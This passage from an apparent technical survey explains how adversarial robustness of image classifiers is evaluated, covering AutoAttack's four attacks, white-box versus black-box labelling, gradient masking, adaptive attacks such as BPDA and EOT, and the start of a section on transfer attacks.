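Square Attack changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that lower the margin. In AutoAttack, it stops after 5,000 queries but follows a schedule designed for 10,000, so it never reaches the smallest squares. An evaluator could run it on a service that returns only scores. The other three attacks need gradients, so the evaluator must have the weights.

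### How the suite combines the results

For an image *i* and an attack *a*, let *s*ᵢ(*a*) be 1 if the model classifies the image correctly both before and after the attack, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy under the suite is

(1 / *n*) · Σᵢ min( *s*ᵢ(APGD-CE), *s*ᵢ(APGD-T), *s*ᵢ(FAB-T), *s*ᵢ(Square) )

The minimum is 0 if any attack succeeds. The result can't be higher than the accuracy under the strongest single attack, and it is lower whenever another attack breaks an image that the strongest one missed.

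In this example of ten images, the model classifies the first nine correctly and misclassifies the tenth even without an attack. The left half of the table shows each attack's result when it runs alone on all nine correctly classified images. The right half shows the results in the suite, where each attack runs only on the images for which every earlier attack failed.

| Attack | Images broken alone | Accuracy alone | Images received in the suite | Newly broken | Accuracy so far |
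|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | 9 | 3 | 60% |
| APGD-T | 1, 2, 4 | 60% | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| FAB-T | 2, 4 | 70% | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Square | 1, 5 | 70% | 5 | 1 | 40% |

The three gradient attacks together leave 50% accuracy, Square alone leaves 70%, and the full suite leaves 40%. The four separate accuracies average 65%, but this average doesn't measure robustness to a sensible attacker, who could run all four attacks and keep whichever result works. Croce and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for reporting such averages.

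Running each attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones saves time and doesn't change the final accuracy, but it makes the counts in a log easy to misread. In the example, the log would show no successes for FAB-T, although it breaks two images when run alone. If Square ran first, its count would be two instead of one. A log in which Square breaks nothing in batch after batch shows only that Square broke none of the images that three stronger attacks had already failed on, not that the model resists Square.

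Published tables can also make Square look stronger than it is. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracies for a CIFAR-10 model from an earlier paper on fast adversarial training, with 45.9% listed for APGD-CE and 43.2% for each of the other three attacks. The text around the table explains that the attacks are cumulative, so the 43.2% in the last column is the accuracy after all four. A reader who sees only the table could conclude that Square is as strong as APGD with DLR. When Croce and Hein ran Square alone against the same model, accuracy was 53.32%.

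The survivor rule also affects the number of queries. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More?* (2025), tested parts of the suite on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On one robust model, 67.8% of the images survived the first three attacks. At 5,000 queries per surviving image, Square should add an average of 3,390 queries per test image, and the measured increase was 3,393.

### The 2020 evaluation

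Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 of them trained for ℓ∞ budgets and six for ℓ2. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one model. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The exception had a published accuracy of 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. Its designers had used a search that took far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

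Some of the published figures came from part of the test set, so small differences mean little. Drops of 30 points are too large to explain that way, and they show how unreliable robustness figures were before evaluators had a standard test. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models are old and defense papers routinely report AutoAttack results.

The highest CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 belonged to a model that Carmon and colleagues had trained with additional data. It shows how little Square may contribute:

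| Attack on the Carmon model | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 89.69% |
| APGD-CE | 61.74% |
| APGD-T | 59.54% |
| FAB-T | 60.12% |
| Square | 66.63% |
| Full suite | 59.53% |

APGD-T alone is within 0.01 percentage points of the full suite, a difference of one image out of 10,000 test images. Square can therefore add at most one image to what APGD-T finds, and it adds none if APGD-CE or FAB-T succeeded on that image.

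On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Square was usually the strongest of the four attacks. One MNIST model was certified to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Square alone reduced its accuracy to 93.97%, the best gradient attack to 94.88%, and the full suite to 93.96%. The true value must therefore lie between 93.32% and 93.96%, and the upper bound is this tight mostly because of Square, which uses no gradients.

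The newer tests in *Less is More?* more closely resemble the Carmon case. On three robust CIFAR-10 models, adding FAB-T and Square to the two APGD attacks broke at most two more images in 1,000, while the full suite took about four times as long to run. On a fourth model, whose defense interferes with gradients, Square broke roughly another 10% of the images. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on ordinary robust models and keeping the full suite for cases where the gradients are suspect. But an evaluator may not know beforehand which case applies, and running Square is one of the less compute-intensive ways to find out.

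### How papers label the suite

RobustBench labels its assumed attacker and its attack suite separately. It describes the attacker as "fully white-box" and the suite as containing "white- and black-box attacks". Other papers often use only one label, and they disagree about which one to use.

Some papers describe AutoAttack as a mixture. *VoteAlign* (2026), on detecting adversarial images, says it combines "white-box and black-box components". *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it similarly and reports each attack separately, using Square's weaker result as a check that the gradient attacks are working. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also calls the suite a mixture, but wrongly gives Square and HopSkipJump as examples of black-box attacks that rely on transfer from other models.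 Both attacks query the target model directly.

Labelling each attack separately is more precise. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, count three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, print a W or a B beside each attack. Even with these labels, readers may not know exactly which attacks were run. Gupta and colleagues describe the first attack as using the Carlini-Wagner loss, a simple difference between logits, but the first attack in the standard suite uses cross-entropy. They may have changed the suite or only misdescribed it.

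Several papers call the whole suite white-box. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) discusses it under that heading. The survey classes attacks that query the target as gray-box and keeps "black-box" for transfer attacks, which would make Square gray-box. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) introduces Square as a black-box attack and, three sentences later, calls it part of "a well-known white-box adversarial attack". *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) names Square as one of the suite's four parts in a list of attacks defined as assuming access to the model's internal parameters. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) includes AutoAttack among the white-box attacks and Square, run separately, as the only black-box one.

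The choice of label for AutoAttack can affect the experiment. *SAFE* (2026), a study of brain-computer interfaces, counts AutoAttack as one of three white-box attacks and runs Square, which is also part of AutoAttack, as one of two black-box attacks. The largest perturbation was 0.05 times the signal's standard deviation for the white-box group and 0.1 times for the black-box group. Square therefore ran in both groups with different maximum budgets, so comparing the groups doesn't cleanly separate attacks that use gradients from attacks that don't.

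*Fight Perturbations with Perturbations* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2021), a paper proposing a defense, instead describes AutoAttack in its section on black-box attacks, which it defines as working without the model's parameters. Its experimental section lists eight white-box attacks and four black-box ones, but mentions AutoAttack separately from both groups.

These examples are too few and too deliberately chosen to show which label is most common, but they show that researchers were still using incompatible labels in 2026. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) avoids the problem by naming the four attacks and their losses without labelling them. Only a reader who already knows the attacks can work out from this what access to the model each one needs.

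The name "AutoAttack" doesn't always mean the same four attacks. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses it for a set of gradient-based attacks, names only APGD-CE and APGD-T, and lists Square separately under another type of attacker. The label "white-box" is correct for those two named attacks without qualification. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, and uses a quarter of the test images. The paper acknowledges that some borderline images survive as a result. Its figures are fair for comparing its own models with each other but not with RobustBench scores, because fewer steps loosen the upper bound on robust accuracy and a sample of 2,500 CIFAR-10 images adds a standard error of about one percentage point.

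### Testing the three labels

"Black-box" is the easiest label to reject. Someone who can only query a model can't run APGD or FAB, so they can't run the full suite. The label would also mislead readers. If told that the Carmon model has a "black-box robust accuracy" of 59.53%, they would conclude that attackers with only query access can reduce its accuracy to that level, but the black-box part of the suite reduced it only to 66.63%. A better score-based attack might reduce it further, but the suite's result provides no evidence of that.

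"Mixed" correctly describes the algorithms and tells readers that the evaluation doesn't depend entirely on gradients. It is a poor description of the attacker, because no attacker has "mixed" access. Readers might take it to mean partial knowledge, which is closer to gray-box, or think that the single figure measures robustness to a white-box attacker and a black-box attacker separately. The figure measures the combined result of all four attacks, which only someone with access to gradients can obtain.

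"White-box" is the right label for the evaluation as a whole, because running a set of attacks requires whatever access the most demanding one needs. Three of AutoAttack's attacks need gradients. The fourth, Square, needs only scores, which anyone with the weights can compute. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy against the best white-box attacker, which is the quantity RobustBench sets out to estimate. The bound may be loose, since AutoAttack is a fixed procedure and doesn't exploit everything such an attacker would know about a particular defense.

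Whether an evaluation is white-box should depend on the access the whole procedure uses, not on whether the evaluator has the weights. Designers nearly always have the weights of their own models. If that were enough, even a test using Square alone would be white-box, and readers would learn nothing about the attack from the label.

AutoAttack should be labelled white-box even when Square produces the whole result, because the label for a procedure shouldn't depend on which part of it happened to succeed. Iijima and colleagues tested an ensemble of four networks, each trained on images with pixels shuffled according to its own secret key. Accuracy was at least 98% under each gradient attack, but 1.54% under both Square and the full suite. The white-box label alone would hide the most important finding, which is that the defense fails against a much weaker attacker who has only scores. Square's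 result should therefore be reported separately as well.

The same experiment shows that "white-box" can be the wrong label even for gradient attacks. Iijima and colleagues describe models encrypted in this way as robust to white-box attacks if the attacker doesn't know the keys. Shuffling only rearranges the pixels, so anyone with the keys could compute gradients through it, and the near-perfect scores suggest that the attacks in this test were run without them. If so, the attacker didn't know the whole system, and the W in the table describes how APGD normally works rather than the access this attacker had. An AutoAttack evaluation should be labelled white-box only if the gradient attacks had access to the complete system, including the defense.

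Wang and colleagues come closest to giving a full label. They mark three attacks as white-box and one as black-box, and state that the evaluation falls under the white-box threat model, in which the attacker knows the classifier and the defense. Other papers could use a shorter label, "white-box evaluation with standard AutoAttack (three gradient-based attacks and one score-based black-box attack)", followed by the norm, the budget and any changes to the suite.

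### What a test with Square alone can support

An evaluator may run only Square, either because the model is available only as a service or because the full suite is too slow. This is a black-box evaluation, even if the evaluator has the weights. The result supports a claim such as "66.63% of the test images were classified correctly after one run of Square Attack with up to 5,000 score queries per image, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255".

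Like any attack's result, that percentage is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. It is also an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best score-based attacker with at least 5,000 queries per image. It doesn't bound accuracy against attackers who have fewer queries or see only labels, because they might do less damage.

The evaluator can't present the figure as an estimate of white-box robustness. For the Carmon model the error would be about seven points, but it can be far larger. In the 2020 evaluation, Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 93.44% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02. Its accuracy under Square was 88.55%, which on its own would have made the model look highly robust. Accuracy fell to 0.18% under APGD with cross-entropy and to 0% under the full suite.

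## When a suite overestimates robustness: masked gradients and untested defenses

Square Attack uses only the model's output scores, yet it sometimes succeeds on images that all three of AutoAttack's gradient attacks missed. A white-box attacker could also run Square Attack, so these cases show a failure of the gradient algorithms rather than a limit on what a white-box attacker can do.

When a suite overestimates robustness, the usual cause is gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless for finding adversarial inputs that still exist within the perturbation budget. AutoAttack includes Square partly to catch such models, and it often does. Other weak defenses have withstood the suite and were broken only by attacks designed specifically for them.

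### One row of AutoAttack's table

The clearest case in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation is a CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues. It uses the *k*-winners-take-all activation function, which keeps the *k* largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose *k* is 2 and a layer computes 0.90, 0.52, 0.50, 0.10 and −0.30. It passes on the two largest values, 0.90 and 0.52, and replaces the other three with zeros. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.53, the second unit's output drops from 0.52 to 0 and the third's jumps from 0 to 0.53. The gradient at the original image doesn't reflect this switch, because it describes only how the output varies while the same two units have the largest values.

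| Attack on the *k*-winners model | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB-T | 79.28% |
| APGD-CE | 39.99% |
| APGD-T | 32.34% |
| Square | 20.44% |
| Full suite | 18.50% |
| Figure published with the defense | 52.4% |

FAB-T broke no images. It estimates the distance to the decision boundary from local slopes, which here are valid only as far as the next jump. Either APGD attack alone refuted the published 52.4%, but Square broke 1,190 more of the 10,000 test images than APGD-T did. The gradients were still somewhat useful, since the APGD attacks broke 194 images that Square missed.

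Croce and colleagues report that Square lowered the accuracy more than 10 points below what the three gradient attacks had reached together. The accuracy after those three attacks must therefore have been between 28.5% and 32.34%, and an evaluation without Square would have reported a figure in that range.

Even the 18.50% estimate was far too high. When Croce and Hein doubled Square's query limit to 10,000 and gave it ten random restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%. Croce and colleagues used 30 restarts and got an accuracy of 7.40%.

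In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke the *k*-winners defense. They reasoned that a model full of small jumps may still have a usable slope on average, so they estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small perturbations of the image and used it to run projected gradient descent for 100 steps. On a *k*-winners network trained on adversarial examples, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. The network was less robust than one with the same training and ordinary activations.

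That attack needs only the model's scores. If it draws new perturbations at every step, it uses two million queries per image, which is feasible for anyone with the weights but for few outsiders. The attackers succeeded because they knew how the defense worked and chose a method to suit it.

### How gradients become useless

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defense's design can spoil its gradients: steps that have no useful derivative, randomness, and very long computations. It also gives a way around each. A badly chosen loss can spoil the gradients too, but that problem lies partly in the attack.

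An overconfident model can saturate the cross-entropy loss, making it so flat that attacks using it fail while an attack that uses a different loss succeeds. One model in Croce and Hein's evaluation, by Pang and colleagues, had been trained with a special loss in place of cross-entropy. It kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE (white-box), 35.82% under Square (black-box) and 0% under APGD-T (white-box). An evaluator who ran only the first two attacks would have seen the black-box attack reduce accuracy by over 50 points more than the white-box one, and would have missed that another white-box attack reduces it to 0%. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the loss used in training, which cut the accuracy of this kind of model to under 0.5%.

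**Non-differentiable steps.** Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. Values of 120 and 121 both become 128, so the slope of the rounding step is zero. The gradient is the product of the slopes of successive steps, so it is zero too.

Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the image forward through the real defense, rounding included. On the way back, the attacker pretends that the rounding step returned its input unchanged, which gives it a slope of 1. For a preprocessing step *g* that changes images only slightly, and a classifier *f*, the approximation is

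∇ₓ *f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇*f* evaluated at *g*(*x*)

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. If no part of the defense resembles the identity function, the attacker can use another smooth function that approximates the hard-to-differentiate layer. The attacker should make this substitution only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the layer in the forward pass too, the attack became much weaker or failed altogether.

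**Randomness.** If a defense randomly shifts or crops each image, a gradient from one draw may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradients from many draws, which works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. AutoAttack has a randomized version that averages 20 gradients at every step. Croce and Hein ran this kind of evaluation on nine models and measured lower accuracy than the designers had reported for all of them. The gap was more than 10 points for seven of the models.

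Randomness can weaken attacks that use scores even more. Square keeps a change if the margin falls, but with a randomized model the margin may fall by chance. On one of the nine models, Square left accuracy at 78.61%, even though Croce and Hein had it average 20 runs of the model before each decision, while APGD-CE left it at 48.81%.

**Optimization at inference time.** Some defenses run an optimization loop on each input before or during classification. The unrolled loop is effectively a very deep network, and gradients tend to vanish or explode as they propagate back through it. If the loop moves each image to a nearby "natural" one, the attacker can search directly among images that the loop leaves unchanged by writing the image as *x* = *h*(*z*), where *h* is differentiable and produces only such images, and optimizing *z* instead of *x*.

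Dent, a defense by Wang and colleagues, updates some of the network's parameters on every batch of test images to make its predictions more confident. An attacker computes a gradient, changes the image and submits it, but by then the defense has updated again, so the gradient is out of date. Wang and colleagues reported that Dent raised one model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 82.3%. They argued that it does not obfuscate gradients, because its updates are deterministic and cause no numerical trouble. The gain is still weak evidence of robustness, because AutoAttack's gradient attacks were always one update behind, and Dent may have only made adversarial inputs harder to find rather than removing them.

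### Tests for masked gradients

Carlini and colleagues recommend running at least one gradient-free attack, one hard-label attack, and a transfer attack from a similar model on every defense. These attacks should succeed less often than the white-box attacks. The hard-label attack is included because some defenses round or threshold their scores, which can stop both score-based and gradient-based attacks.

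The comparison has to be made image by image, because the totals can look normal even when the gradient attack is faulty. Suppose a model classifies 200 images correctly, a gradient attack breaks 100 of them and Square breaks 60. If 25 of Square's 60 are images that the gradient attack missed, robust accuracy on this set is at most 37.5% instead of 50%, and something is wrong with the gradient attack. Carlini and colleagues advise checking such images for a common feature that explains why the gradient attack missed them.

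Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs:

- A single large gradient step does better than many small ones.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds errors that the gradient attack does not.
- A larger perturbation budget barely raises the success rate.
- With no limit on the perturbation, the attack still fails on some images.

The last two can expose a false claim without any new attack. One defense that Tramèr and colleagues examined, an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where no ten-class model can beat guessing. At the ordinary budget of 0.031, they cut its accuracy from the reported 57% to 5%.

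A suite can still overestimate the robustness of a model that passes these tests. Square may do worse than the gradient attacks because the gradients are useful, or because the defense hampers both kinds of attack. Carlini and colleagues say randomized models are the most common kind of model on which existing gradient-free attacks fail.

A model can also fail a test and still have some robustness. Croce and Hein evaluated nine MNIST models at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and Square was the strongest single attack on at least eight. Its lead over the best gradient attack on those eight ranged from about 0.6 to 5.6 points. One of the eight has a certificate, which shows that the best gradient attack overestimated its robustness by at most 1.56 points. Square's lead was a reason to distrust the gradient attacks' exact figures for these models, but it did not mean that the defenses provided no real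 robustness.

AutoAttack now applies a version of the rule automatically. Croce and colleagues added a warning that appears when Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks. When they described it, only the *k*-winners model on their leaderboard had triggered it. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, the threshold is 20 images. With a sample of 500, two images are enough to cross it, so a warning on a small sample is little more than a reason to look closer. A missing warning is also weak evidence, since a single short run of Square may miss adversarial examples that a longer run would find.

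### What RobustBench leaves out

Croce and colleagues decided that a leaderboard with one standard attack could not treat every kind of defense fairly, so RobustBench's entry rules exclude three kinds of model:

- **Models whose gradients are generally zero**, for example because they round their inputs. An evaluator would need either score-based attacks, which are usually weaker, or a BPDA attack built for that model, which is hard to standardize.
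- **Models with any randomness in classification.** EOT often works on them, but not reliably enough.
- **Models that run an optimization loop on each input.** Computing gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive, and evaluators usually have to design special losses by hand.

The suite also prints a warning when a model appears to break one of these rules. Designers must publish a paper describing the method and share the trained model with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Without this, the leaderboard can list a model temporarily and mark it as unverified.

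Croce and colleagues exclude these defenses because they lack a reliable standard test for them. They accept that randomness can improve robustness, and they say they will relax the rules if somebody finds such a test. Until then, they prefer a narrower leaderboard to one with badly inflated scores. Some inflated scores can still get through, since the *k*-winners model satisfies all three rules and scored 11 points too high under the standard suite. For such cases, the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, and the maintainers invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks.

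### A masked model that the randomized suite missed

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) produced gradient masking without any of the usual causes. They put a small image-denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only this front end on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with a tiny learning rate. The front end barely changed the images, was fully differentiable, and had a skip connection, a shortcut that normally helps gradients flow.

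An ordinary ResNet-18 classified about 91% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under projected gradient descent. With the front end attached, it classified 88% correctly under the same attack and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. The Square attack reduced accuracy to 1%, so the standard AutoAttack suite, which includes Square, would have shown that the model was not robust.

Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such models and picked one at random to answer each query. They also tried classifiers that had a little adversarial training, at a budget of 2/255. The table shows the results for these classifiers at the usual budget of 8/255, on 500 images.

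| Model with front end | No attack | After gradient attacks | After adding Square | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random choice of three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

When the standard version of AutoAttack detects a randomized model, it prints a warning and recommends the randomized version instead. Boytsov and colleagues say the warning is easy to miss. Following it does not help here, because the randomized version contains only the two APGD attacks with EOT and so cannot show that Square does better. Boytsov and colleagues added Square, but it broke only about eight more images. Square compares the scores from successive queries, and each score may come from a different network.

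For comparison, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the time scored 71.1%. Someone who trusted the suite would have concluded that a model with a true robust accuracy below 20% was by far the most robust in the world. RobustBench would have rejected the model because it was randomized, but researchers also run AutoAttack on their own models outside the leaderboard, which is how Boytsov and colleagues say they ran into the problem.

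The suite failed when a model combined masked gradients, which stopped APGD, with randomness, which stopped Square. Random choice alone did not cause the failure. Another test combined three different architectures without front ends. When the members had been trained at 2/255, the combined model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 29%, close to the members' average of 30% under projected gradient descent.

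Boytsov and colleagues used a simple adaptive attack. Because the front end returns nearly the same image it receives, they removed it, ran APGD on the classifiers behind it, and fed the resulting images to the complete model. AutoAttack's gradient attacks could already compute exact gradients of the whole system. To do better, an attacker had to know that the front end existed and realize that it could be ignored.

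### Full access without knowledge of the defense

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the specific defense it targets. A standard AutoAttack run with access to the complete model is a white-box evaluation, but it isn't adaptive, because Croce and Hein fixed its algorithms and settings before the defense existed. The information an attack takes from the model can vary independently of what its designer knows about the defense, as four of the results above show.

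| | Attack fixed in advance | Attack designed for the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Uses gradients | APGD with EOT on the random choice of three: 92.4% | APGD on the classifiers behind the front end: 18.2% |
| Uses only scores | One run of Square on a *k*-winners network: 20.44% | Smoothed gradient estimates on a *k*-winners network: 0.16% |

The two *k*-winners results may come from different networks, but in both rows knowledge of the defense made an enormous difference.

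Defenders have repeatedly underestimated that difference. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that all claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the study's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Without additional adversarial training, four fell to 0% accuracy, two to 5% and 9%, and the partially broken one to 55%. The other two defenses, both forms of adversarial training, kept 47% and 15% accuracy at different perturbation budgets.

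Tramèr and colleagues report that designers tested almost no defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. They picked 13 recent defenses from three leading conferences and circumvented every one, although the designers had tested nearly all of them with some form of adaptive attack. They needed no new techniques. The designers had mostly used the right tools badly, and the successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers.

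Sometimes the designers had simply stopped testing too early. One ensemble kept 48% accuracy under a ten-step attack with small steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. Another attack, published after the defense, reduced it to 0%.

In other cases, the attack optimized the wrong objective. One defense had a separate detector for each class and used only the one for the class that the model predicted. Its designers tried to fool all the detectors at once, which is much harder than necessary. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11% when Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, fooled only the detector for that class, and kept the best result.

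A third defense blended each input with random other images and averaged the predictions. Its designers tested it with what they called an adaptive attack, which averaged several ready-made adversarial examples but did not account for the blending. An attack that averaged gradients over the random blends cut accuracy from 57% to 43.9%, only slightly above the 42.5% of the same model without the defense. A defense can therefore be "circumvented" without accuracy falling to zero. Tramèr and colleagues aimed to show that the original figures were too high, and some of the defended models kept real robustness from their adversarial training.

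They also compared their results with AutoAttack's on four of the defenses. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two that the hand-designed attacks broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject adversarial images, because it is designed only to cause a wrong label, not to evade a detector.

### The zero-knowledge attacker

Some papers assume a weaker, "zero-knowledge" attacker, who doesn't know that the defense is there. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for this threat model. Carlini and Wagner had used it in an earlier paper, but only to show that certain defenses failed even against such a weak attacker. Others then cited that paper to support the assumption. Carlini and Wagner say they regret not making their purpose clear, and they ask people to stop citing the paper that way.

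A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know which defense is in use but may have all the model's weights. This attacker is easy to confuse with a black-box attacker, who can't see the weights but may well know the defense, perhaps because the company has advertised it or published a paper about it. It would be strange for a real person to have the weights without knowing the defense, since someone with the complete model can inspect it. But an evaluator who only runs a ready-made suite on a new defense is in effect testing against such an attacker.

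Such runs are still useful. Tramèr and colleagues recommend reporting them, preferably in an appendix, to show that simple methods don't break the defense. A run that breaks the defense is conclusive, but if the defense holds, the real evaluation still has to be done.

### How far adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because of an informal rule: for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. The rule applies to a suite of attacks as well as to a single one, and the randomized ensemble by Boytsov and colleagues nearly demonstrates it.

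A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work. They noticed that human experts keep reusing the same building blocks, so they wrote a program, Adaptive AutoAttack, that searches for a good combination:

1. It tries removing layers of the network, or replacing them in the backward pass as BPDA does, and keeps the version that is easiest to attack.
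2. It tests 64 combinations of attack algorithm, settings and loss on a sample of 100 images.
3. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and tests again, until one attack is left.
4. It repeats the search on the images that this attack did not break, and normally ends with a sequence of three attacks.

Trying many options helps because the best choice depends on the defense. Against a defense that encodes pixel values in a stepwise form, replacing the encoding with the identity in the backward pass left 18.5% accuracy, while replacing it with a small trained network left 3.7%. Against a defense based on JPEG compression, the identity worked better, leaving 9.6% accuracy compared with 14.9% for the trained network.

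Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 defenses, after adding BPDA to AutoAttack to make the comparison fair. On 10 of them, the program found adversarial examples for between 3.0% and 50.8% more of the test images. On the other 14 it did about as well, usually in half the time. Both the count of 10 and the top of the range depend on extra computation. With the default settings, the program reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained *k*-winners model to 63.56% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, barely lower than the 64.91% under AutoAttack. With a more generous time limit, accuracy fell to 17.70%, but the program's attack took 38 hours to run instead of under two.

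The gains came almost entirely from unusual defenses, such as detectors, randomized models and models with masked gradients. On five leading RobustBench models, all based on adversarial training, the two programs' results differed by less than 0.1 points. So AutoAttack's figures for conventional adversarially trained models are probably close to what a wider search over known techniques would find.

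It is less clear how well the program would do against a new kind of defense, because its building blocks come from earlier attacks, including ones that experts had designed for some of the 24 defenses. To address this, Yao and colleagues compared it with three expert attacks that were not among its building blocks. On one detector-based defense, the program reduced accuracy to 26.87%, while the expert attack reduced it to 31.6%. On the other two defenses, it came close to the expert attacks but did not match them. It reduced accuracy to 2.31% and 3.07%, compared with 0.16% and 0% for the expert attacks.

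Yao and colleagues disagree with Tramèr and colleagues less than it seems, since they say that they have automated only some of the process and that people are still needed to invent new kinds of attack. They also assume an attacker who knows less than a full white-box attacker, with access to the model's implementation but not its training data or training method. A program like theirs can help designers avoid the most common mistakes, such as using a poor loss or too few steps, but it cannot certify that a defense has no weakness outside the program's list.

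### Adaptive evaluation of image defenses in 2026

Some defense papers now go beyond running a standard suite. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, propose a detector that uses a second network to check the classifier's answer and rejects the image if that network gives the predicted class too little probability. They tested it with attacks that try to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. In one test, they took candidate images from AutoAttack, which cannot attack detectors itself, and refined each with 80 more gradient steps that took the detector into account. They also attacked each rival detector directly, using that detector's own score.

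On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 57% of the adversarial images that fooled the classifier also got past the detector, which was set to reject around 5% of normal images. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 3.0, the share was 95.6%. That budget is six times the usual one, so the two percentages don't show how the detector's performance differs between the two norms at ordinary budgets.

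Three ℓ∞ attacks gave almost the same result, between 57.1% and 57.5%. This agreement offers limited reassurance because all three rely on gradients of the same two networks. Carlini and colleagues warn that running several nearly identical attacks adds little to running one. A score-based or hard-label attack on the complete system would have been a better check for masked gradients.

An adaptive attack can leave other weaknesses unmeasured. Jung and Szyller (2026) give the attacker full knowledge of the defense, but they focus on the choice of test images. They relabeled 1% of the training images with a plausible wrong class, trained a CIFAR-10 model on adversarial examples, and checked which false labels it had learned. They then searched for perturbations within 8/255 that would make the model predict the true label. This worked on 91.10% of the images whose false labels the model had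 learned, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of normal test images.

Jung and Szyller's 91.10% result concerns how unevenly robustness is spread. A model can have a respectable average on ordinary images and still be very easy to fool on the ones an auditor picks. The figure is not a corrected estimate of how often attacks succeed, because they deliberately chose images close to a decision boundary, and pushing a model back towards the correct label may be easier than pushing it away.

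## Transfer attacks: gradients from one model, errors in another

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can use gradients from another model, called a surrogate, to compute adversarial images. The attacker then submits these images to the target model, which sometimes gets them wrong too. The attack needs no scores from the target and no repeated queries, so a company that hides its weights and limits queries is still exposed.

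### How a transfer attack works

1. Obtain a surrogate *f′* that does the same task as the target *f*, by downloading one or training one.
2. With full access to the surrogate, find a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that makes the loss *L*(*f′*(*x* + δ), *y*) as large as possible. Projected gradient descent will do.
3. Submit *x* + δ to the target.

The attacker doesn't use the target until the third step. The attack works when the two models' gradients point in similar directions. Suppose that, for three pixel values, the surrogate's loss rises at rates of 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2, while the target's rises at rates of 0.5, −0.6 and −0.1. The attacker sees only the surrogate's rates, so they raise the first value by ε, lower the second by ε and raise the third by ε. This increases the target's loss by about (0.5 + 0.6 − 0.1)ε = 1.0ε. An attacker with the target's own gradients would have lowered the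 third value instead and increased the loss by about 1.2ε, so the surrogate's gradients were enough to achieve most of the possible increase. But if the surrogate's second rate had been +0.4, the attacker would have raised all three values, and the target's loss would have fallen by about 0.2ε.

Researchers measure this agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. It is about 0.85 in the first case above.

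### White-box on the surrogate, black-box on the target

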